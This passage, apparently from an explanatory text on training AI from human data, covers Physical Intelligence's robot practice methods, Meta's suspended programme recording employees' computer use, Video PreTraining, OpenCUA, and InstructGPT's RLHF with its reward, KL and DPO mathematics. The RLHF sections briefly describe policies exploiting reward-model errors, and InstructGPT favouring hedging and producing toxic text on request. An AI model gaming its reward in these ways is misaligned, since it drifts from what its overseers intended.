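Much of the gain probably came from speed. If practice halved the failure rate from 20 to 10 per cent but left the robot's pace unchanged, throughput would rise by only an eighth. To double throughput, the robot would also have to work about 1.8 times as fast. Amin and colleagues say that corrections mainly fix large mistakes and do little for speed. They did not use corrections for T-shirts because the robot had become nearly as fast as the expert operators, so it was hard for anyone to step in and do better.

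According to the company's announcement, the success rate for making espresso more than doubled. Since the final rate was above 90 per cent, failures would have fallen from more than half of attempts to less than a tenth. The paper reports a much smaller improvement, with failures roughly halving, and its figure is the safer one to use.

Recap also outperformed two other methods trained on the same T-shirt data. Advantage-weighted regression, which copies better actions more strongly, produced a fairly reliable but much slower policy. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, remained stable only when the researchers kept its updates small, and it performed poorly. However, PPO is poorly suited to data collected in large batches from older policies, as this data was, so the result is weak evidence of how PPO would perform if the robot could learn continuously.

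The demonstrations clearly added some new ability, since a model trained on images and text cannot move an arm until it has learned from examples of arm movements. Practice mostly made the robot faster and more reliable at what it could already do sometimes. Reliability is a much larger part of being able to do a task for a robot than for a language model, because a language model can make many attempts at a mathematics problem, while a robot that spills the coffee has to start again with a clean cup.

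The company ran the espresso robot from 5.30 am to 11.30 pm. Another robot assembled 59 chocolate boxes in a factory, and a third folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home it had not seen before. These runs show that the policies can work for hours, but the company chose which demonstrations to present.

### From specialists to a general model

Recap produced a separate specialist model for each task. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained one general model on demonstrations, videos of people, the practice data from π∗0.6 and other robot attempts, including failures and human interventions. They labelled each attempt with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. People assigned the scores and marked the mistakes. When the robot works, its prompt specifies high speed, top quality and no mistakes.

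π0.7 roughly matched the π∗0.6 specialists on their own tasks and had higher throughput in varied laundry and box building. When Ai and colleagues left the robots' own attempts out of the training data, the model did worse on all of these tasks, especially in throughput. Leaving out the labels also made it worse. Experience that a specialist gains in practice can evidently improve a general model, provided that the training data marks which parts are worth copying.

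People can also correct π0.7 with a few spoken instructions, which take much less work than hundreds of guided movements. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes how staff talked a robot through putting a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which they had collected no demonstrations. They then used the recorded instructions to train the part of the system that chooses the next sub-task, and the robot became much better at doing the job alone. According to Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026), the success rate was 5 per cent without instructions and 95 per cent with human guidance. The company did find two training episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, along with some related data from another robot, so the task was not entirely new.

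In another test, π0.7 folded shirts with a larger, heavier robot for which it had no laundry data. It succeeded about as often as human operators did on their first attempts with that robot. These operators had collected the original laundry demonstrations that the model learned from, and they had an average of 375 hours' experience with remote control.

### Who has checked the figures

All the performance figures for π∗0.6 come from Physical Intelligence. A 2026 conference version of the paper repeats the main claims, but conference acceptance does not mean that anyone has rerun the experiments. Exame points out that robotics has no widely accepted standard tests, which makes the company's claims about π0.7 hard to check as well.

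Other groups have rebuilt Recap. *RePO-VLA* (2026) adapted an open-source reproduction to a different robot because official code and trained models were not available when the paper was submitted. It compared Recap's learning step with its own method on a fixed amount of data, without Recap's repeated practice, and concluded that neither method had proved better overall. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots, used a modified Recap as a baseline, with a separate value function for each task and a stricter cut-off for positive labels. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) combines demonstrations, HG-DAgger corrections and a version of Recap, and it too always labels human-controlled movements as positive. These studies can show whether Recap is useful elsewhere, but they don't confirm the espresso, laundry or box results.

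### What the teachers get back

The operators know they are teaching a machine, unlike people whose ordinary computer work becomes training data. Amin and colleagues thank them in the paper, and presumably the company pays them. Their work is still necessary, because people have to judge the attempts, step in when the robot goes wrong and reset the scene afterwards.

Companies that supply data can get a more direct return. In February 2026, Physical Intelligence published results for its partner Weave's laundry robot, which ran π0.6, the model on which π∗0.6 is based. Including Weave's data in the early training halved the number of human interventions per load and reduced repeated missed grasps by 42 per cent. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets other companies upload demonstrations, train a model, test it and use its failures to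 decide what to demonstrate next. After four days of this process, one early customer, Almond, had a model that smooths the edges of parts for its own robots. Physical Intelligence also expects to learn from customers' use of the service how to improve its next models.

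## Meta: recording employees' computer use

In April 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began recording how its US employees used their computers, to collect training data. Unlike Physical Intelligence's operators, who set out to teach a robot, these employees were doing their ordinary work. Meta suspended the programme, the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), after two months. It has published no training method or results, so outsiders know far more about what the employees supplied than about what any model learned from it.

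### The April memos

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, wrote in a memo on 20 April that the aim was for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to do most of the work while employees directed them, reviewed their output and helped them improve. He wanted the agents to see where a person had felt the need to intervene and to do better next time. π∗0.6 learned from its operators' corrections in much the same way.

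The next day a research scientist announced the recorder to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the unit that builds the company's models. It would log mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites and take occasional snapshots of the screen, according to a Reuters report on both memos carried in Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). The stated reason was that Meta's models still had trouble with things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and employees could help "simply by doing their daily work".

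The tool covered contingent workers as well as full-time staff. Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’* lists Gmail, Google Chat, the code editor VS Code and Meta's internal AI assistant among the approved apps, and reports that the tool did not cover phones. A pop-up asked employees to enable the tool. When they asked how to opt out, Bosworth replied that they could not on a work laptop.

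By late May the recorder appeared to collect much more than the memos had suggested. CNA's *Meta tool to track employee mouse clicks on collision course*, another Reuters report, put the number of apps and websites it covered at more than 200. Some employees complained that the tool had used up a month's home internet allowance within days. One employee used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to analyse the tool's log files and concluded that the tool also collected code changes, web addresses and anything copied to the clipboard, and stored the data unencrypted. Other employees replicated the analysis. A Meta spokesperson called its conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but would not discuss the specific claims.

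The employee argued that so much data could teach an agent far more than how to click on a dropdown menu. The agent could learn which menu to open, what to select, which document to paste the result into and what to do next. Choosing the next step is a large part of an office job. Meta's public explanation covered only the operation of menus, although Bosworth's memo had described agents that would do most of the work.

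### From flyers to suspension

*Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that employees put up flyers in at least five US offices on 12 May. The flyers called MCI an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" and asked people to sign a petition, according to The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026). Meta was due to start laying off 10 per cent of its workforce on 20 May.

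The petition demanded that Meta stop collecting computer-use data for training. In the copy posted by zeroonetwothree, *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative*, the organisers also say that employees had asked which privacy reviews the company had carried out, and that nobody had shown them a completed one. heise online's *After protests* reports that some other employees kept ignoring the consent pop-up, while others found a way to disable the program in their device settings.

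Meta relaxed the recording rules somewhat on 2 June. Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in the unit, told employees in a memo that they could pause the recorder for up to 30 minutes at a time and could request an exemption. Khaleej Times' *Meta scales back internal mouse-tracking tech plan, citing staff concerns* (2026) reports that he stood by the original privacy protections, which he said had gone through several layers of risk review. The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* notes that the memo gave no criteria for exemptions. Meta also said only a few engineers could see the raw data.

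That assurance had failed within three weeks. An employee filed a high-priority security report showing that anyone at Meta could access data from the programme. According to the security notice, which WIRED saw and reported on in *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*, 45,000 tables were exposed, containing prompts to AI tools, private conversations and employee performance data, among other things. Paul and Singh, in *Meta to pause internal mouse-tracking tech while examining data security issues*, quote an employee who had looked at tax and medical information on a work computer and believed that thousands of others had too. Meta announced on 22 June that it was pausing the programme. It said it had no indication that any employee had accessed the data improperly.

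In mid-September the programme was still suspended. Meta had not cancelled it and indicated that participation would be optional if it resumed, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). By then the petition had more than 1,800 signatures.

Accounts differ on whether Meta trained a model on the recordings. Quartz (2026) describes the data as going into Meta's AI training pipeline. Business Standard reports that Meta has not explained how it used the data or whether it trained a model on it. Both could be right, since a company can collect and process data for training and then not use it.

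### How a recording becomes a policy

OpenAI had already shown in 2022 that recorded keystrokes and mouse movements could train a capable policy for Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and combine them into tools. There is a vast amount of Minecraft video online, but it doesn't show which keys the players pressed, so behavioural cloning has no actions to copy.

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining*, solved this with a small amount of recorded play and a second model. They paid contractors about $20 an hour to play while a program recorded the screen, the keys and the mouse. About 2,000 hours of these recordings trained an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action at time $t$ from the whole clip, including what happened afterwards:

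$$p_\phi(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_T)$$

A policy has a harder job, because it has to choose the action from what it has seen so far:

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

In both formulas, $a_t$ is the action, $o_t$ is the image on the screen, and $T$ is the last moment of the clip. Suppose a menu is closed in one frame and open in the next, with the cursor resting on it. Anyone who sees both frames can tell that the player clicked, but predicting the click from the first frame alone requires some idea of what the player was trying to do. The inverse dynamics model can therefore learn from much less data than the policy can.

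The model correctly identified about 90 per cent of key presses in recordings it had not been trained on. Baker and colleagues then used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video and trained a policy on the labelled video by ordinary behavioural cloning. The players in those videos did not know they were supplying most of the training data.

| Stage of training | What the agent could then do |
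|---|---|
| Cloning from 70,000 hours of labelled video | Chop down trees, make planks and build a crafting table, which takes a skilled player about 50 seconds |
| Further cloning on videos and recordings of early play | Make wooden tools, then stone ones |
| Reinforcement learning, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe | Make the diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent of ten-minute games |

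A skilled player may need 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to make a diamond pickaxe. Baker and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on a policy with random parameters, and it earned almost no reward. R1-Zero needed a base model for the same reason. During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty kept the agent close to the cloned policy, so that it would still have the skills it had copied from people when it got a chance to use them.

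The agent playing Minecraft was literally using a computer. It saw the screen and moved a virtual mouse 20 times a second, and it had to drag items around a menu to make a tool.

Baker and colleagues estimated that about $2,000 worth of recordings, roughly 100 hours, would have been enough for most of their results. If just 10,000 Meta employees ran the recorder for one eight-hour day, they would produce 80,000 hours. Office software varies far more than one game does, so 100 hours would surely not cover it, but the estimate suggests that a company could begin with paid volunteers and find out how much more it needs.

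### What office recordings leave out

Meta's recorder captured keystrokes and clicks directly, so the company would not need an inverse dynamics model to label its own employees' work. It could train one on their recordings and use it to label other screen videos, such as software tutorials, though Meta has never said it planned to.

A click's position means little without an image of what was on the screen, and occasional snapshots would leave many clicks without one. The log also doesn't record what the employee was trying to do or whether she succeeded. If she opens two wrong menus before finding the right one, a policy that copies every action will learn to open the wrong ones first.

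*OpenCUA*, by Xinyuan Wang and colleagues (2025), gives a good idea of how much work it takes to fill these gaps. The researchers built a recorder for personal computers and used it to collect about 22,600 tasks from people who had agreed to demonstrate them. The tasks averaged about 19 steps and covered more than 200 applications and websites across Windows, macOS and Ubuntu. Each recording came with a written instruction stating the task.

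The researchers first had to turn thousands of tiny events into a short list of actions. Their software kept each click but discarded the mouse's path to the button, and it joined separate key presses into typed text. It then matched each action with an image of the screen. For a click, it used a frame from before the mouse began to move towards its target. In a later frame, the cursor would already be over the right button, and the policy could learn to click wherever the cursor was instead of working out where to put it.

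A small model learned very little even from this cleaned data. Wang and colleagues trained it on the images and actions alone, which showed what people did but not why. The model completed 4.4 per cent of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer use.

They therefore had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the missing reasoning. For each step, they prompted it to compare the screen before and after the action and judge whether the action was correct and useful. In a separate prompt, they asked it to write what a person might have been thinking, including a remark on any mistake in the previous step. The policy was not trained to copy the wrong steps, but it could still learn from the remarks how to notice an error and recover. This is another way to address compounding errors, which also affect robots trained by copying.

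The largest model trained this way, with 72 billion parameters, completed 45.0 per cent of tasks in a corrected version of OSWorld. The general-purpose model it started from, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, completed about 5 per cent. This large gain did not come from the recordings alone. The training data also included images labelled with the positions of buttons and other controls, and the reasoning came from a commercial model that could already use a computer. Some of the improvement may also have come from teaching the starting model to turn what it already knew about software into clicks.

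Reasons that another model writes afterwards may also differ from the person's own. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, tried to record people's reasons more directly for its *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) by asking annotators to think aloud as they worked. Meta could not have got such commentary from employees who were just doing their jobs, although their chats and emails might have given some clues.

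### Do agents still need to watch people work?

Agents have improved very quickly on the OSWorld benchmark. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced it, reported that people completed about 72 per cent of its 369 tasks and the best model about 12 per cent. In February 2026 Anthropic reported 72.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 on the corrected version of the test. In March OpenAI reported 75.0 per cent for GPT-5.4, up from 47.3 per cent for GPT-5.2. These are the companies' own figures, and newer models have presumably scored higher.

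So at least two of Meta's competitors had matched the human score before Meta announced its recorder in April. As far as anyone knows, they did it without recording their whole workforces.

They may still have used a great deal of recorded human work. Neither company has published its training data in detail, and a laboratory can pay contractors to record tasks. Meta itself had good access to such data. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI and put Scale's co-founder in charge of its new superintelligence team. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* points out that Scale built its business on contractors' workflow data.

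Computer tasks are also easier to check than shirt-folding. In OSWorld, a script inspects the machine at the end of each task, for example by checking whether the right file exists with the right contents. The same kind of script can supply a verifiable reward, so an agent can practise on thousands of virtual machines without anyone watching. UI-TARS-2 combined demonstrations with this kind of reinforcement learning, much as the Minecraft agent had, and scored 47.5 per cent on OSWorld.

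An agent may not need to be good at using the dropdown menus in Meta's memo if it can write a program to do the same work, such as filling in a spreadsheet. Epoch AI (2025), a research organisation, found in *What does OSWorld tell us about AI's ability to use computers?* that an agent could complete about 15 per cent of OSWorld's tasks with typed commands alone, and could replace much of the clicking with short programs in another 30 per cent.

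This suggests that Meta's stated reason for the recordings was already weak when the programme began. The employee who analysed the log files had identified a better reason. OSWorld tasks are short and come with clear instructions, while office work runs over days and depends on knowing who to ask and which of four similar documents is the current one. No public benchmark score shows that agents have learned this, and it is hard to write a script that checks it. Recordings of real work might well help agents learn it, but they would have to be long and detailed and include the content of messages and documents, which would also make them the most intrusive for the people recorded.

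### Consent, law and who benefits

In leaked audio of a meeting on 30 April, quoted by Common Dreams, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the programme by telling employees that models learn by watching "really smart people do things". He expected that having thousands of strong engineers build tools and solve tasks would improve the models' coding faster than competitors could improve theirs. The argument has some merit, at least for a model that only copies what it is shown. He also said that no human was watching what employees did on their computers. Meta's spokespeople said the company would use the data only for training and never to assess employees' performance.

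Employees objected partly because they worried that the recorder would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. The exposure in June made that worry hard to dismiss. Zuckerberg's assurance didn't address the privacy concern, because people can object to a permanent record of their messages even if nobody has read it yet.

Employees also feared that they were training their replacements. Meta described agents that would help people with everyday tasks, but it announced the recorder a month before large layoffs, and Bosworth's memo described agents doing most of the work. Nobody outside the company can say whether the recordings would have led to anyone losing their job, but employees had good reason to ask. Meta offered them no share of any gains from the models. As far as the published accounts show, they received their normal pay and the prospect of better tools.

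US law gave Meta's employees little help. According to TechRadar's *Meta is logging employees’ keystrokes and screenshots to train AI agents*, American companies generally only have to tell employees about monitoring. Biometric Update's *Meta tracks employee keystroke data for agentic AI model training* reports that Meta's staff had also agreed, when they joined, to let the company monitor their work devices. But an employee who accepts a security scan of her laptop has not obviously agreed to let Meta use the data to train a model to do her job.

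In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires employers to have a legal basis for processing personal data, disclose what they collect and meet strict conditions for sensitive data such as health information. They must also respect the purpose for which they first collected the data. Kleanthi Sardeli of the privacy group NOYB told Reuters that employees' chats exist for work communication, and that feeding them to an AI model is incompatible with that purpose.

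Meta installed the recorder only on US employees' devices, but it also captured European data. In a question-and-answer document, the company told staff abroad that the tool would capture their emails and chats with any American colleague who had it enabled. Meta told the Irish Data Protection Commission, its main privacy regulator in the EU, that such data fell outside the tool's "primary purpose". CNA reports that a legal case could depend on whether the capture counts as incidental or as monitoring.

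Meta also said that it would separate the data from anything that identified an employee, so that nobody could look up or delete one person's records. It presented this as a protection, but European law requires companies to be able to do both. The separation also may not have protected people very well, because a private conversation can identify the people in it even without their names.

Making the programme optional would meet the employees' most basic demand, at least in the United States. It might not be enough in Europe, where regulators doubt that employees can freely agree to something their employer wants. The European Data Protection Board, in *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent* (2020), considers it unlikely that an employee could refuse workplace monitoring, such as cameras, without feeling pressure to agree. An American employee asked to join a voluntary version of MCI during a round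 of layoffs might feel similar pressure.

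## InstructGPT: training a language model on ranked answers

Meta's recorder captured people doing their ordinary jobs. To train InstructGPT, a family of language models described in March 2022, OpenAI instead paid people to write answers and to rank answers from its models, and these people knew they were teaching a machine. The method grew out of earlier experiments with simulated robots.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

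People can recognise a good backflip, even though it is hard to write a formula that rewards one and nobody can demonstrate one with the body of a one-legged simulated robot. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built a training method on that ability.

Their program showed a person two clips of the robot moving, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. A reward model learned to predict the person's choices, and a policy learned by reinforcement learning to get high scores from it. The person then compared new clips of the policy's behaviour. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright each time. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, so they knew exactly what they wanted.

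The policy started untrained, so this ability was new. Very little of it came directly from the person, who supplied the goal that the robot learned to achieve through practice in the simulator. Each comparison had four possible replies (the first clip, the second, equally good, or impossible to compare), so 900 of them contain at most 225 bytes of information.

The comparisons also had to include new behaviour as the policy changed. In one test with simulated feedback, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, a video game like table tennis, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward model had learned only from early, clumsy play and had captured only part of the goal.

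### What the labellers supplied

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of the time. They hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and through Scale AI, and chose them with a screening test. The training data had three parts:

| Part | Training prompts | What the labellers added | Use |
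|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | About 12,700 | A written answer | Imitation |
| Rankings | About 33,200 | An order, from best to worst, for 4 to 9 answers from the models | Training the reward model |
| Practice prompts | About 31,100 | Nothing | Reinforcement learning |

Labellers wrote most of the prompts for the demonstrations. Most of the others came from OpenAI's customers, who had typed them into a test page with a notice that the company might train on their prompts.

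Ranking is an efficient way to collect preferences. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. But these comparisons overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled them into one collection, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, so they processed all the comparisons for a prompt together.

Labellers agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time. A second group, who had produced none of the training data, agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. People choosing between two answers at random would agree half the time.

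### From rankings to a score

A ranking says which answer is better, while reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects the two. If the answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$ have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a person prefers the first is:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

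Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, a function that turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model scores one answer 1.2 and another 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model predicts a 73 per cent chance that a labeller will prefer the first.

Training then lowers a loss over pairs in which the labeller preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

If the labeller preferred the first answer, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If she preferred the second, it is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards each other.

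Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, point out that comparisons reveal only differences between scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73 per cent. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scale so that the labellers' own demonstrations scored zero on average. Christiano and colleagues note that Elo ratings work in the same way. One point of reward corresponds to a lead of about 174 Elo points.

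The InstructGPT reward model was a language model with 6 billion parameters, whose last layer the researchers had replaced with one that outputs a single number. In a separate test, reward models correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of the choices of labellers whose data they had trained on and 69.6 per cent of the choices of other labellers. Both figures are close to the rate at which labellers agreed with each other, so a single score probably could not have predicted many more of their choices.

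### The KL penalty and its solution

A policy can exploit a reward model's errors, especially on answers unlike those the reward model learned from. The objective therefore subtracts a KL penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model as it was after training on the demonstrations. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new policy's answers. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference policy.

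This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why this policy is the best, substitute $\pi^*$ into the objective and collect terms:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every policy, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$.

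Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give either of two answers, and the first scores one point higher. With $\beta = 0.5$, the better answer becomes $e^{2}$, or 7.39, times as likely as the other, so its probability is about 88 per cent. With $\beta = 2$, it is only $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65, times as likely, and its probability is about 62 per cent. With $\beta = 0.5$, the policy stops at 88 per cent because going further would add more to the penalty than to the average reward. Always giving the better answer, for example, would raise the average reward by 0.12 and the penalty by 0.18.

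Ouyang and colleagues used a weight of 0.02, at which the formula gives almost all the probability to the better answer. They stopped training after 256,000 sampled answers, presumably with the policy still well short of that extreme.

### Direct Preference Optimization

Reinforcement learning of this kind is laborious, because engineers have to train several models and generate new answers throughout. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to avoid it. The solution above gives the best policy for any reward, so it can also give the reward for which a particular policy is best. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

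$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute in practice. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. $Z(x)$ appears in both, so it cancels. Substituting the difference into the reward model's loss, with the policy in training $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, gives the loss for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO):

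$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho_w}{\rho_l}\right)$$

Here $\rho_w$ is the probability that the policy being trained assigns to the preferred answer, divided by the probability that the reference policy assigns to it, and $\rho_l$ is the same ratio for the other answer.

This is consistent with the numbers in the earlier example. If a policy moves from 50 and 50 per cent to 88 and 12 per cent, $\rho_w$ is 0.88/0.50, or 1.76, and $\rho_l$ is 0.12/0.50, or 0.24. With $\beta = 0.5$, the implied reward difference is 0.5 × ln(1.76/0.24), or about one point.

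At the start of training, the policy is the same as the reference, so the implied chance of either answer being preferred is 50 per cent and the loss is 0.69. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other. The update is weighted by how wrong the implied ranking is. This weight is 0.5 at the start and falls to 0.27 once the preferred answer is a point ahead. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

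The language model GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time. It preferred summaries from PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI had used for InstructGPT, to the human-written ones about 57 per cent of the time. When people compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO's summaries 58 per cent of the time. DPO's inventors ran these tests themselves, on models of at most 6 billion parameters, so the results show that the simpler method was competitive but not that it was better in general.

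*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with much simpler and more stable training. In its basic form, the method learns from a fixed collection of comparisons while the policy changes, which is the weakness Christiano and colleagues found with Pong. Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that the best comparisons are on-policy, which loosely means that the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one. Teams can get closer to this by collecting new comparisons between rounds of training.

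### What changed in the model

Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. They preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The researchers had chosen that prompt through a contest between two of them.

The researchers also trained two versions of GPT-3 on public collections of academic language tasks, using about a million examples from each collection. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to these models 78 and 79 per cent of the time. Such collections consist mostly of classification and question answering, which made up only about 18 per cent of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent.

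InstructGPT was also more truthful than GPT-3. On tasks where an answer should use only the text provided, such as summarising, it made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. The evidence from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, is less clear. Ouyang and colleagues say in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but they describe the improvement as small in their detailed results. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

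When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent less toxic text than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more of it than GPT-3. Labellers had put helpfulness to the user first when they made the training data, so they had more or less taught the model to follow such requests.

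The training also lowered scores on several academic tests, including reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing a sensible ending to a passage (HellaSwag) and translating French into English. To limit these declines, the researchers mixed the original task of predicting internet text into the reinforcement learning. This reduced all the declines and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, but the scores for DROP, SQuAD and translation remained below GPT-3's. A stronger KL penalty worked less well. It lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading scores.

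Some faults probably came from the labellers' instructions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict the result, then listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain matters, and the reward model learned to favour hedging. When asked why people eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT explained at length instead of rejecting the premise, because few training prompts had contained false premises.

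### New knowledge or a new manner

A model with 1.3 billion parameters almost certainly contains less knowledge than one with 175 billion. Labellers preferred the small one because it did what they asked, which suggests that training mostly changed how the model used knowledge it already had. In one published example that supports this, the researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a story about a time-travelling frog. GPT-3 could plainly write French, but it continued the prompt with more French requests for stories instead of writing one. InstructGPT wrote the story, although about 96 per cent of its training data was in English.

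InstructGPT's training used less than 2 per cent of the computing that GPT-3's original training had used, which supports the same conclusion.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) generalised this idea into the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in its first training on text, and later training teaches it which format and style to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for the later training.

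They tested it by training a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 demonstrations, with no rankings and no reinforcement learning. Three-quarters of the demonstrations came from online forums and how-to articles, and the researchers wrote 200 of the answers themselves in a consistent style. On 300 new prompts, people judged LIMA's answer at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65 per cent of the time. LIMA matched or beat GPT-4 in 43 per cent of cases. Adding 30 example dialogues made LIMA much better at holding a conversation.

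This is strong evidence about style but weaker evidence about ability, because people comparing two fluent answers may not notice which one is better reasoned. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tests with objective scores. Across several sizes of Llama and Mistral models, performance in mathematics, coding and other skills kept rising with the number of examples, following a power law. They concluded that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) similarly objects that the small-sample studies show that superficial methods work to some extent, but not how much of the later training is superficial.

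A steady rise does not prove that the extra examples add new ability, since more examples might just draw out old ability more reliably. Vergara-Browne and colleagues blame the dispute partly on undefined words such as "knowledge". They use the program lengths described earlier to define how much information a base model already holds about a task:

$$I(T_\delta; \theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

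$C(T_\delta)$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score $\delta$ on the task $T$ without the model, and $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is the length of the shortest one with access to the model's parameters $\theta$. On this reading, the hypothesis is that a base model makes short programs sufficient for many tasks that would otherwise need long ones. LIMA's 1,000 examples are one fairly short program, and the power law describes how the score improves as the program gets longer, so both results can be true. The researchers decline to say how short a program must be to count as superficial, which seems right, but it leaves the original argument unresolved.

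Later studies divide the credit differently. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model learned the form of an answer from minimal examples of it, and reinforcement learning then improved the model's reasoning. *Represented but misread* (2026) finds support for the hypothesis in how models represent a text they have read. But in some models, including Gemma 3, less of that information was available at the point where the model gives its answer after the later training than before it. Such training can evidently make a model worse at using information it still represents.

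*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that later training cannot bring out an ability the model did not acquire in its initial training. The evidence from search agents and synthetic tasks, described earlier, casts doubt on this as a general rule. Christiano's robot had no earlier training and still learned a backflip from human preferences, because it could practise. The weaker claim, that the labellers mainly taught a capable model to do what people asked, holds up well for InstructGPT.

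### One score for people who disagree

A reward model gives each answer one score, regardless of who is asking. Critics object that this averages over people who want different things. The effect is worse than averaging, because the policy can favour a small majority's preferences out of proportion to its size.

Suppose 60 per cent of labellers prefer a short answer and 40 per cent a long one, and the reference policy is equally likely to write either. The Bradley-Terry model fits this with a reward difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, the same as if every labeller were slightly unsure. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives the short answer 60 per cent of the time. This rises to 69 per cent with $\beta = 0.5$ and to over 98 per cent with $\beta = 0.1$, at which point the minority almost never gets the answer it wants. The choices also don't record how much anyone cares, so the majority's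 mild preference outweighs the minority's strong one.

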